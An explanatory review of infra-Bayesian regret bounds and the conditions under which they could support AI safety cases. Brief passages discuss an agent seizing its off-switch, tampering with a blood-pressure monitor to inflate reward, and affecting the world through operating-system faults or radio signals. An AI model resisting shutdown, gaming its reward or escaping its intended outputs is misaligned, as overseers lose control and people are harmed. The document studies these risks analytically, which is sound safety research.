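# Infra-Bayesian regret bounds as premises in AI safety arguments

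## Background: regret, uncertain hypotheses and safety cases

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose world is too complex for them to describe in full. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it within the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that aims to prove that particular designs for artificial intelligence (AI) will do what their users want. The theory's central results are regret bounds, theorems that limit how much reward an agent can lose compared with a stated benchmark. These theorems concern specially designed algorithms, but most AI systems in use are neural networks. Their behaviour results from gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts very large numbers of weights to reduce error on training data. An argument that an AI system is safe might cite a regret bound as one step. How well the bound supports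 the argument depends on what the theorem assumes and exactly what it limits.

### Regret and learnability

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. In each round, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, from the history of everything that has happened so far. An environment is a rule that determines the probabilities of the next observation from the history and the latest action. A hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the world that the agent considers as it learns. In the classical theory, each hypothesis is a single environment.

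Regret is the reward an agent loses over a period by acting as it did and not by the benchmark policy. The classical benchmark is the best policy for the true environment, which someone who knew the environment from the start would choose. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ over $T$ rounds, with reward $r_t$ in round $t$, the expected regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,T)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

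An agent can play two slot machines. Machine A pays one coin with probability 0.6 and machine B with probability 0.4, but the agent does not know which is which. Always playing A would earn 600 coins on average in 1,000 rounds. An agent that alternates between the machines earns 500 on average, so its regret is 100 and keeps growing by 0.1 coins a round. A better agent tries each machine 100 times and then stays with the one that paid more often. The 100 plays on the worse machine cost it 20 coins on average. It then picks the wrong machine about twice in a thousand cases, which adds roughly 0.3 coins to its expected regret.

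In the unlucky cases, even this agent stays wrong forever. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, reviews a standard remedy, the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm. It scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a margin that shrinks the more that machine is played, then plays the machine with the highest score. With $K$ machines and rewards between −1 and +1, its expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most $8\sqrt{KT\ln T}+3K$ in every environment of this kind. For the two machines above and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 946 coins, which is useless because always playing B would lose only 200. For a million rounds, it is about 42,000 out of a possible 200,000. A second bound, which uses the 0.2 difference between the machines' average payouts, lowers this to about 2,200. The square root is unavoidable in the worst case, since for any policy there is some environment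 in which the regret is at least $\sqrt{KT}/10$.

A hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each length of time $T$, has regret per round that goes to zero as $T$ grows, in every environment of the class. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, gives the equivalent definition for an agent that discounts later rewards, and proves that bandit environments are always learnable. Environments with finitely many hidden states are also learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other. A regret bound adds a rate to learnability. It is a theorem that an algorithm's regret stays below a stated function of time for every hypothesis in the class.

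That guarantee applies in each environment, so it differs from a good average over environments. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior $\zeta$, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis. Averaging the regret over the prior gives the Bayesian regret $\sum_\mu \zeta(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,T)$. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.99 to the environment in which A is the better machine and 0.01 to the reverse. An agent that always plays A has a Bayesian regret of only 0.002 coins a round, but if the unlikely environment is the real one, its regret is 0.2 coins in every round. Matolcsi shows that the two standards agree in the limit for a countable class and a prior that leaves no hypothesis out, since Bayesian regret per round then goes to zero exactly when regret per round goes to zero in each environment. Over any finite time they can differ greatly, because a bound on Bayesian regret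 becomes a hundred times weaker for a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.01. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the programme, Kosoy asks for guarantees in each environment partly because we observe only one universe, and a good average over many possible ones is no reason to expect good performance in ours.

### Traps

A trap is an action whose bad consequences can't be undone. Matolcsi illustrates the difficulty with two environments. In the first, moving left in the opening round brings the best possible reward in every round from then on, and moving right brings the worst. In the second, the directions are swapped.

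If the best reward is 1, the worst is 0, and a policy starts by going left with probability $p$, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and $pT$ in the second. These sum to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more for any $p$. No policy has low regret in both environments, because the agent has to move before it has seen anything that could distinguish them. A class that contains both is therefore not learnable, whatever other hypotheses it holds.

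Each of these environments is perfectly learnable alone, by the policy that suits it. The regret comes from uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. If a single environment instead contains a fair coin that decides, after the agent moves, which direction was the good one, the regret disappears because the benchmark policy faces the same coin. The agent still ends in the worst outcome half the time. Regret measures what an agent loses by not knowing its environment, so an agent with zero regret can still suffer permanent harm.

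Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that no short run of mistakes is very harmful. Matolcsi points out that the real world is full of traps, most obviously death, and that infra-Bayesianism does not by itself remove them.

### Worlds outside the hypothesis class

The classical bounds above assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses in the class. When this assumption fails, the damage may be slight or serious. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates both cases with an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed, unknown bias. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the agent gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ on the next flip. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half, which is the best description in the class. If they instead come in runs of doubling length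 (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the estimate never settles. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, but every flip in the next run shows the other side.

A larger hypothesis class would include this sequence, but no class that an agent can use will include everything. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argued that each hypothesis must take less computation than the agent itself, because the agent has to work with all of them. The world contains the agent and much else, so an exact hypothesis of the world would take too much computation. There is also a logical obstacle, since an agent that read a perfect prediction of its own next action could do the opposite. Predicting other agents raises the same problem. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice,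 the simulation never ends.

A reader of Gelb's essay questioned the argument from computation with a counterexample. Suppose a learner must find out whether a hidden function returns the size of the largest set of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest set with no connections. Both are intractable to compute in general, but the learner can tell which it is by asking for the function's value on a single network in which every point is connected to every other. A learner can therefore sometimes identify a hypothesis that it could never simulate. Someone replied in the same discussion that this was true but that such cases were contrived. For realizability to hold in practice, the reply continued, someone would have to write down a class that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe, which is extremely implausible. The counterexample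 weakens the general claim that a learner must be able to run its hypotheses, but it does not show that the true world is in the class.

### Credal sets, laws and the maximin value

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others may be anything, even a sequence that no computer could produce. A single probability distribution cannot express this, because it assigns probabilities to the other bits too. Averaging over many distributions does not help, since the result is again a single distribution.

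A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, used when no single distribution can be justified. (Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures never changes the worst case.) Kosoy explains the decision rule with a classic puzzle about an urn that holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Suppose the probability of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a bet costs 40 dollars and pays 100 if the ball is red. In the worst case the bet loses 10 dollars on average, so an agent that judges by the worst case refuses it. It refuses the same bet on black for the same reason. A Bayesian would have to accept at least one of the bets, because the probabilities of red and black add up to one, so they cannot both be below 0.4. In experiments, many people value both bets on such an urn less than bets on an urn that they know to be half red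 and half black.

A law is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis: it constrains what the environment may do and leaves the rest open. In the simplest setting, a law $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of possible outcome distributions. Its maximin value is the best expected reward an agent can guarantee against the worst environment the law allows:

$$V(M)=\max_{a}\;\min_{\nu\in M(a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[r].$$

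Suppose the law for the slot machines is now that A pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, which may change from round to round, while B pays with probability 0.4. The worst case is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so the maximin choice is B, with a value of 0.4. A Bayesian who took the middle of A's range, 0.5, would play A.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret against a law by putting this value in place of the classical benchmark:

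$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\,\models\, M}\Big(T\cdot V(M)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big).$$

The maximum runs over every environment $\theta$ consistent with the law, meaning that in each round, whatever the history, the outcome comes from a distribution in the credal set for the chosen action. The environment may switch between those distributions and may react to the agent's earlier actions. Over 1,000 rounds, the benchmark for the slot machines is 400 coins. If A pays with probability 0.7 throughout, an agent that always plays B still has no regret against this law, although it forgoes 300 coins. Other laws in the class prevent such waste. Several laws can be true of one environment, and Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret on all of them will do about as well as the highest maximin value among the true ones, or better. If the class also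 includes the law that A pays with probability at least 0.6, the benchmark rises to 600 coins, which the agent can reach only by learning to play A.

Infra-Bayesianism thus still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one law in the class must be true of the world. A law that permits anything always meets this requirement, but it makes the guarantee empty, because when anything may happen an agent can secure only the lowest possible reward. A useful law has to rule out some environments without ruling out the true one.

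### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy set out the agenda in 2018 as an attempt to treat AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, within a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. It already sketched hypotheses that were sets of environments, an idea that Kosoy and Appel developed into infra-Bayesianism from 2020. By 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed more problems, organised around the defects of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that no computer can run. It also described a proposed alignment protocol based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension in which hypotheses describe a physical universe and the computations it runs. Kosoy was fairly optimistic about the approach and wrote that most of the work remained to be done. The community around it is small. Petillo, introducing an interview with Kosoy, names the Machine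 Intelligence Research Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund as supporters. Appel works at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Gelb also continued the work on Bayesianism, and Kosoy's 2025 affiliation was the Technion in Haifa. Kosoy has also recorded lectures for trainee researchers, and Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint have organised a course on the underlying learning theory. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), a newer group working on the practical side, built a small working agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

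### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A regret theorem can be one of its premises, but only in conditional form: if the theorem's assumptions hold, regret stays below the bound. The safety case also needs separate evidence that the assumptions hold and an argument that low regret makes the system safe enough.

In one example from Kosoy's thesis, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a small town where residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The law fixes the expected total number of these trips, at a value the algorithm does not know, but leaves the split between the two destinations open, because it depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The reward is the negative of the time drivers spend at red lights. Kosoy proves that regret over $T$ days grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, measured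 against the best waiting time that fixed settings could guarantee under the worst driver behaviour the law allows. A town council could use this to argue that waiting times will come close to that level or improve on it, but it would need traffic counts to show that the total is stable. The theorem would not support an argument about collisions, because the reward does not include them.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy compares a proof of alignment to a proof that a cryptographic protocol is secure, since a security proof does not protect a user who picks a birthday as a password. On this view, a proof moves the question from the AI's behaviour to the model's assumptions, so people at least know what they have to check. Checking those assumptions may take physics or cognitive science as well as mathematics. A regret bound has seven conditions to check, including whether the reward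 captures the values at stake and whether the software that runs is the algorithm in the theorem.

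## What a regret bound would have to say to support a safety argument

The British nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, and engineers now also write them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety cases to the most capable AI models, quotes a definition that limits a safety case to one operating environment, so a case never shows that a system is safe in general. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as a rule that connects evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a coding agent and adds warrants, which state what a step depends on, and defeaters, which record what could undo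 a claim. A regret theorem would enter such a case as evidence, and most of the difficulty lies in justifying the warrants.

### From low regret to low harm

Suppose a hospital wants to let an agent set drug doses, one dose per round. Let $h_t$ be the harm to the patient in round $t$, from 0 for none to 1 for a serious but curable reaction. The best possible reward is 1, and the agent's loss $\ell_t=1-r_t$ is the amount by which its reward falls short of that. For a law $M$, let $\ell^*(M)=1-V(M)$, the average loss per round that the best policy can guarantee in the worst environment the law allows. If an algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds is at most $B(T)$, its expected total loss is at most $T\ell^*(M)+B(T)$. The hospital is willing to accept an average harm of $\eta$ per dose, so it has to establish this chain:

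$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\Big]\;\le\;T\,\ell^*(M)+B(T)\;\le\;T\eta.$$

The theorem proves only the middle inequality, and only under its own assumptions. The hospital has to supply everything else, seven conditions in all.

| Condition | What has to be true | Inequality that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The theorem's loss measures what people care about, and not only an observed reward signal. | First |
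| Coverage | The real world satisfies some law in the hypothesis class. | Second |
| Benchmark | The maximin value under that law is itself safe. | Third |
| Irreversible harm | The bound holds where traps exist. | Second |
| Rate | The bound has explicit constants and is small enough at realistic time scales. | Third |
| Computation | An algorithm that can actually run attains the bound. | Second |
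| Match | The deployed system, with its hardware and side effects, is that algorithm. | First and second |

The argument needs all seven conditions to hold. An assessor who gives each one an independent 95% chance of holding should put the chance that they all hold at about 70%. If any condition fails, the agent may still be safe, but the theorem no longer gives the hospital a reason to think so.

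### Values, coverage and the benchmark

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what the agent observes. The dosing agent's reward might come from the readings on a blood pressure monitor, in which case an agent that found a way to disturb the monitor could have high reward, low regret and sick patients. People also care about things that nobody observes directly. Kosoy's example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is the number of people who suffer from malaria. An obvious repair is to reward the agent with the expected value of the unobserved quantity, given what it has observed. If $U(x)$ is the value of the true state $x$ and $d$ is the agent's data, the new reward is

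$$U'(d)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(x)\mid d\,].$$

Kosoy objects that this expectation averages over possible worlds, whereas a regret bound is supposed to hold in each world. Suppose the monitors show healthy patients, with a 99% chance that the readings are right and a 1% chance that the monitors are faulty and every patient is being harmed. The repaired reward is 0.99, so the loss is 0.01 per round. In the world with faulty monitors, the harm is 1 per round, a hundred times the loss that the theorem limits. The first inequality fails in that world, and improving the regret bound would not restore it.

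The loss can also miss harm that arrives in small steps. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small ones. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand what each step was doing. Regret bounds suit this situation best because no single decision would matter much, but the loss would score the steps incorrectly.

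A law that allows more environments is more likely to cover the real one, but it gives a weaker benchmark. Suppose the hospital considers two laws. Under the first, the best dosing rule harms at most 0.1% of patients, however the patients vary. Under the second, it harms at most 5%. The second law is easier to support from hospital records, because it is true whenever the first one is. But if the agent's regret over a million doses is at most 2,000, the first law limits the total loss to 3,000 and the second only to 52,000. Nearly all of the loss permitted under the second law comes from the benchmark, so faster learning would barely reduce it.

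The hospital can cite the strictest law in the class that it has good evidence for, since the bound applies to every true law. That evidence can go out of date, because a new drug or a different group of patients could make a true law false. This is one reason safety engineers treat a safety case as something to maintain for the system's whole life, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes.

### Two thousand lost rounds

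Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the benchmark policy has no loss. A regret bound of $2\sqrt{T}$ then means that the agent's expected total loss over a million rounds is at most 2,000, an average of 0.002 per round. That average may be very good.

However, the bound permits total loss in any 2,000 rounds. They could be the first 2,000, while the agent is experimenting, the last 2,000, or the doses for the sickest patients. Since the theorem limits an expectation, it also permits a 0.2% chance that all million doses are wrong. Infra-Bayesian bounds hold in the worst environment that the law allows, but even there they limit only a total over rounds. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, raises the same problem for online training, in which a system keeps learning from the cases it meets. An average-case regret bound leaves single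 errors possible, and an argument from average behaviour gives little assurance when an attacker can force the system into a rare, unsafe state.

A good test record does not remove the problem, because the further an agent's losses have stayed below the bound, the more it can lose later without violating it. Suppose the bound holds at every $T$ and the agent has lost only 500 in its first million rounds. By round 1,001,501 the bound has risen to about 2,001.5, so the agent could suffer a total loss in every one of the 1,501 rounds after the first million without violating it.

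If one catastrophe, such as a patient's death, counts as much as 1,000 ordinary errors, losses range from 0 to 1,000. The theorem covers losses between 0 and 1, so the hospital has to divide every loss by 1,000, apply the theorem and multiply the result by 1,000. The bound becomes $2{,}000\sqrt{T}$, which is two million for a million rounds. An ordinary error in every round would give a total loss of only one million, so the bound does not rule out even that, and it allows 2,000 deaths. The hospital could wait for the average bound per round to fall back to 0.002, but this takes $10^{12}$ rounds, by which time the bound allows two million deaths.

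A sharper theorem might keep the total at 2,000 even with the larger losses, but that would still permit two deaths. To guarantee that the chance of any death stays below 1%, the hospital would need a bound of less than 10 on the expected loss over the million rounds. The lower bound on regret for slot machines, $\sqrt{KT}/10$, is about 141 for two machines and a million rounds. Even in that simple problem, the unavoidable regret from finding the better machine can be more than ten times the hospital's limit.

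Christiano gives the general form of this calculation. If $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can change the final outcome, and $k$ is the number of rounds before the system can learn from what it has just done, the goal is a total loss of order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ compared with an aligned system. With a constant of 2, a catastrophe score of 1,000 and no delay, this gives the two million above, and a delay of 100 rounds multiplies it by 100. Christiano considers the bound meaningful only when $\rho k$, the damage AI systems could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. He calls such situations low-stakes and proposes to solve alignment for them first, leaving catastrophes as a separate problem.

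Taylor and colleagues (2016) consider a different kind of guarantee for safety-critical systems, that after a certain period the system makes no significant mistakes. A precedent is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner may admit ignorance a limited number of times but must be accurate whenever it answers. Unlike a regret bound, a guarantee of this form specifies which rounds are safe.

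### Irreversible harm

Scoring a death at 1,000 treats it as one very bad round, after which the agent carries on as before. A trap is worse because the loss continues. Kosoy formally defines a trap as a state that forces a linear lower bound on regret once the agent reaches it (quoted in Steven Byrnes, 2021, *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*). The agent then loses at least some fixed amount per round, whatever it does.

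A bound of $2\sqrt{T}$ would be useful if it did hold in a world with traps. If falling into a trap adds 1 to the regret in every later round, then over a million rounds the bound would limit the probability of a fall at the very start to 0.2%, since any higher probability would push the average regret above 2,000. The protection would weaken towards the end, because a fall in the last 2,000 rounds adds no more regret than the bound permits. The bound would not cover harm that continues after the millionth round.

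The usual regret theorems assume that there are no traps, meaning actions whose harm cannot be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially work by trying every possible behaviour. Anyone who cites such a theorem in a safety case therefore has to assume that no irreversible harm is possible, which is often what they need to show. Without that assumption, an agent has to learn which actions are safe by some means other than trying them all, for example from an advisor who already knows.

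A single mistake can also do great harm in an environment with no traps in the formal sense. If every mistake takes 100,000 rounds to undo, one mistake could lose 100,000 rounds' worth of reward. Regret bounds therefore usually grow with the environment's diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another. A safety case needs to include this number and a check that the benchmark policy avoids traps, since regret excludes any harm that also occurs under that policy.

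### Rate and the password game

A proof of learnability alone is no use to the hospital, which needs to know how long the learning takes. A useful bound has explicit constants that are small enough for the bound to be meaningful over the life of the system. Kosoy's password game shows that even a very simple environment without traps can take an extremely long time to learn.

The agent sits at a terminal with a secret password of $n+1$ binary digits and types one digit per round. After the last digit, the terminal opens if the password was right. Otherwise it clears the entry. While the terminal is open, the agent gets a reward of 1 each round it types 0, and typing 1 restarts the game. The reward is 0 in every other round. The agent can always start over, so no action is irreversible.

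With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 possible passwords. A failed attempt rules out only the password tried, so an agent that tries them one by one needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or 10.5 million rounds. In the first million rounds it can try only 50,000 passwords, which gives it a less than 5% chance of getting in. Its expected regret over those rounds is about 976,000, since the benchmark policy enters the correct password at once. With 60 digits, an agent that played a billion rounds a second would need about 1,100 years on average.

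The game looks easy by the two measures one might expect to matter. Its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that describes it, is about $n$, and its diameter $\tau$ is $n+1$. It seems reasonable to hope for a regret bound of the form

$$\tilde O\big(K^{\alpha}\,\tau^{\beta}\,T^{\delta}\big),\qquad \delta<1,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are fixed numbers and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Such a bound would mean that simple worlds are quick to learn. To see why it is impossible, let the game run for $T=2^n$ rounds. The agent has time to try at most one in every $2(n+1)$ passwords, so its expected regret is close to $2^n$. The hoped-for bound is about $n^{\alpha+\beta}\,2^{\delta n}$. Because $\delta$ is less than 1, this falls below $2^n$ once $n$ is large enough, whatever the other two exponents are. With 60 digits, $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\delta=1/2$,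 the formula gives about 2.7 trillion (leaving out the hidden factors), while the actual regret is more than 500 quadrillion.

The example does not exclude a bound with a factor of $2^K$. With that factor, a 100-bit description of the world would multiply the bound by about $10^{30}$, and any realistic description is far longer.

Kosoy proposes to avoid this problem by changing the benchmark. A password is random, so no amount of intelligence would help an agent infer it, and it seems unfair to compare the agent with a policy that knows it from the start. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests dividing the description of a world into a structured part, such as the rules of the terminal, and a random part, such as the password. A bound could then grow exponentially only with the length of the random part. Kosoy offered this in 2023 as a form of bound to hope for, but did not prove it.

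The password game is less of a problem for safety than for learning theory. An agent that never guesses the password has very high regret but hurts nobody. Regret counts both missed opportunities and injuries, so a regret bound is stronger than a safety case strictly needs. If the loss counted only injuries, an agent could meet the bound by leaving the terminal alone. The hospital would still want some guarantee that the agent is useful, because it could prevent all injuries from the agent by never switching it on.

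### Computation and match

A regret bound is stated in terms of rounds of experience, and it may hold for an algorithm that no computer could finish running. Kosoy distinguishes statistical learning theory, which ignores computing time, from computational learning theory, which takes it into account. The difference is large for any detailed model of the world, because the time needed to find the best policy in a general model grows with the number of joint states. Ten objects with ten possible states each have ten billion joint states. If traps are possible, finding the policy that does best on average is intractable even when the agent has only a few simple hypotheses to choose between. UK AISI therefore asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware used for today's largest models. Many existing results concern ideal reasoners such as Solomonoff inductors, which weigh every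 possible computer program as an explanation of the data.

Engineers can usually replace an intractable algorithm with a faster approximation. But a regret bound proved for the original algorithm doesn't apply to the approximation unless someone also proves a limit on how much worse the approximation performs.

The match between theorem and system fails most obviously when the deployed system is a trained network and the theorem is about something else. The same worry arises for guarantees about debate, a training method in which AI systems argue before a judge, since proofs about the game's equilibrium apply only if training comes close enough to it. No one can check which algorithm a network implements by reading its code, either. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a template for arguing that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks, and notes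 that because modern AI is opaque, evidence about its behaviour has to come from tests rather than proofs. Tests can show that a network behaved well on the cases tried, but they don't establish how it will behave on the untested cases that a regret bound is meant to cover.

Even a perfect copy of the algorithm runs on a physical machine. Byrnes explains that the criterion and the proof in Kosoy's approach refer only to the agent's intended output, such as text on a screen. A program might also affect the world by exploiting a fault in the operating system or by using the computer's memory to send radio signals. The model does not include these effects, so the regret bound does not limit them. Kosoy suggests running the agent under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. This is possible in principle but extremely slow, so meeting the match condition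 this way could violate the computation condition.

### The case for proofs

Kosoy argues that a proof is worth pursuing despite so many conditions by comparing it with proofs in cryptography, which leave people with only the assumptions to check. Many cryptographic protocols rest on the assumption that a certain function is one-way, meaning easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the assumption is true, the protocol withstands every attack that the model covers, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Cryptographers have not proved that the functions they use are one-way, but decades of failed attempts to reverse them give good reason to believe it. Kosoy told Petillo that a theory of agents might likewise rest on well-supported conjectures.

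The alternative, in Kosoy's view, is trial and error, in which companies adjust a system until a problem disappears. This fails when a problem goes unnoticed or has no quick fix. Measurements alone cannot rule out such a failure, because a trend observed in today's systems may break when the systems become more capable or the algorithms change, and without a theory nobody has grounds to say where it will break.

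The comparison with cryptography works well for the structure of the argument but less well for the confidence it provides. A cryptographic assumption is a mathematical statement shared by many protocols, so every failed attack on it supports them all. Most of the seven conditions, however, concern a single deployment. Evidence that a law is true of one hospital's patients is not evidence about another hospital, and evidence that one machine has no unintended outputs does not cover the next machine. Checking the assumptions again for each deployment may be most of the work.

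An early-stage safety case can be useful before its conditions are met. The RobotCorp case argues that a full case would be possible once the company had put certain controls in place and gathered certain evidence. This supports a decision on whether to fund more work, but not a claim that the coding agent is safe to deploy. A regret theorem with a list of unverified assumptions could support the same kind of decision, since the list shows what to investigate next.

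### Criteria first or algorithms first

Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, describes two ways of looking for a safe design. Some researchers start with a kind of system that might become very capable, such as a neural network or a model of the human brain, and look for ways to make it safe. Others, including Kosoy, first write down a precise criterion that would make any system safe if it were met, and then look for an algorithm that provably meets it. One of Kosoy's criteria is the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. Another, more ambitious criterion is that the AI should pursue the user's goals in light of the user's beliefs.

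A regret bound connects the two halves of the criteria-first approach, since a bound on a well-chosen loss also limits how far the agent can fall short of the criterion. Byrnes illustrates this with the off-switch problem. Many researchers expect a capable agent to resist being switched off, because it can achieve very little afterwards. The criteria-first reply is that taking control of the switch would score badly on the agent's objective, so an agent with a proven regret bound will not do it. Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy, because making an agent accept correction looks very hard for every design that seems capable enough to matter, and the reply doesn't seem to explain how it overcomes that difficulty.

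Kosoy replied with a comparison to cryptography, where a security proof also covers all attacks without discussing them one by one. Nobody calls such a proof too easy, because the hard work went into proving it.

The off-switch argument relies on assumptions that the seven conditions make explicit. The loss has to register a seizure of the switch, even if the agent hides it (values). If the seizure is permanent, it is a trap, so the bound has to hold where traps exist. A bound of $2\sqrt{T}$ over a million rounds would limit the chance of a permanent seizure at the start to 0.2%, but would allow the agent to seize the switch with certainty near the end. The seizure also has to go through the agent's intended output, or the theorem does not cover it (match). The argument is valid if all of this holds, but a theorem that assumes there are no traps cannot support it.

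More fundamentally, Byrnes doubts whether anyone will be able to prove such a bound for a very capable agent without first solving the familiar problems of alignment. To outperform people at research, an agent has to invent new concepts. Byrnes argues that this takes trial and error with thoughts, in which the agent sets itself subgoals, plans how to learn more and notices which ways of thinking succeed. Such an agent may develop goals its designers never intended, including control of its off-switch. If preventing this requires a special design feature, no regret bound can hold for designs without it, and any proof will have to address the problem explicitly. Byrnes stated low confidence in this argument and thought Kosoy should continue the work.

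Kosoy agreed that agents need to learn about their own thinking, and was already working on a formal model of such learning. In that model, and in Bayesian learning generally, the danger Byrnes describes would appear as a harmful hypothesis among those the agent starts with. Kosoy also denied having any particular class of algorithms in mind, since the approach specifies only what an algorithm must achieve. The two therefore disagree mainly about how hard the proof will be and what it must contain. If Byrnes is right, the ordinary methods of learning theory will not extend to agents capable enough to be dangerous, and a bound for simpler agents will be weak evidence that a similar one can be proved for dangerous agents.

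## The proved regret bounds: robust bandits and episodic reinforcement learning

The simplest guarantee in infra-Bayesianism concerns bandit laws, under which the possible outcomes of a round depend only on the action the agent takes in that round. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that every class of bandit laws is learnable if the number of actions is finite. The agent usually plays the action with the highest average reward so far, and it tries the others less and less often without ever stopping completely.

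Suppose that a law $M$ is true, and let $a^*$ be the action with the best worst-case reward, $V(M)$. Whatever the environment does within the law, each play of $a^*$ has an expected reward of at least $V(M)$, so after many plays its average is very unlikely to be much lower. The agent therefore always has at least one action with an average of about $V(M)$ or better, and it prefers another action only while that action's average is higher. Since the share of exploratory rounds shrinks to zero, the agent's own average reward ends up at roughly $V(M)$ or above, without the agent having to work out which law is true.

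Even if the environment exploits this rule to keep the agent on a worse machine, the agent may have no regret. In the earlier slot machine example, A may pay with any probability between 0.3 and 0.7, while B pays with probability 0.4. Suppose A pays with probability 0.7 for the first 1,000 rounds and 0.3 from then on. A's average falls to 0.4 only around round 4,000, when the agent moves to B. By then the agent has played the worse machine for 3,000 rounds, but it has no regret because it has earned about 1,600 coins, which matches the benchmark of 0.4 a round. An agent that moved to B as soon as A got worse would have earned about 1,900.

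### A continuum of actions

Kosoy notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that existing algorithms for adversarial bandits, where rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round, already work when there are only a few actions. The thesis therefore concentrates on large or infinite sets of actions. A regret bound for these sets needs some regularity in how the laws depend on the action, because an agent can't try every action if there are infinitely many.

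One of its examples is a patient who sees a doctor every month. In a simplified version with two symptoms, the doctor chooses the doses $x$ of several drugs. The first symptom appears with probability $f(x)+\theta g(x)$. Medical studies have established $f$ and $g$, but $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, differs from patient to patient. The second symptom follows no known pattern and may depend on the whole history of treatment. Each value of $\theta$ defines a law, which fixes the probability of the first symptom for each choice of $x$ and does not constrain the second.

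Classical methods do not fit this problem. A standard bandit algorithm would need a fixed probability for the second symptom as well. An adversarial algorithm could handle an unpredictable symptom, but with infinitely many doses it would need the reward to vary regularly with the dose. That condition may fail here, because a small change in dose might trigger a large change in the second symptom.

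Kosoy's theorem covers laws that restrict the average outcome through equations. The equations must be linear in the outcome probabilities and in the unknown parameters, as they are for the patient. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too abruptly. With finitely many possible outcomes, rescaling the reward is enough to satisfy both conditions on the reward.

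The algorithm, imprecise UCB or IUCB, extends the Upper Confidence Bound method from actions to laws. It keeps a set of parameter values that the data have not excluded, initially all of them. It picks the value in this set with the highest maximin reward and repeats the action that is best under that value. For the patient, this means giving the same combination of doses every month while recording how often the first symptom appears. After $\tau$ rounds, the average outcome is accurate to within about $\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$, where $\eta$ is a setting of the algorithm. IUCB repeats the action until the remaining set is at least $2(Z+1)$ times wider than this margin in the direction the data can measure, where $Z$ is the dimension of the parameter space. It then discards every value outside the margin and starts again with the most favourable value left.

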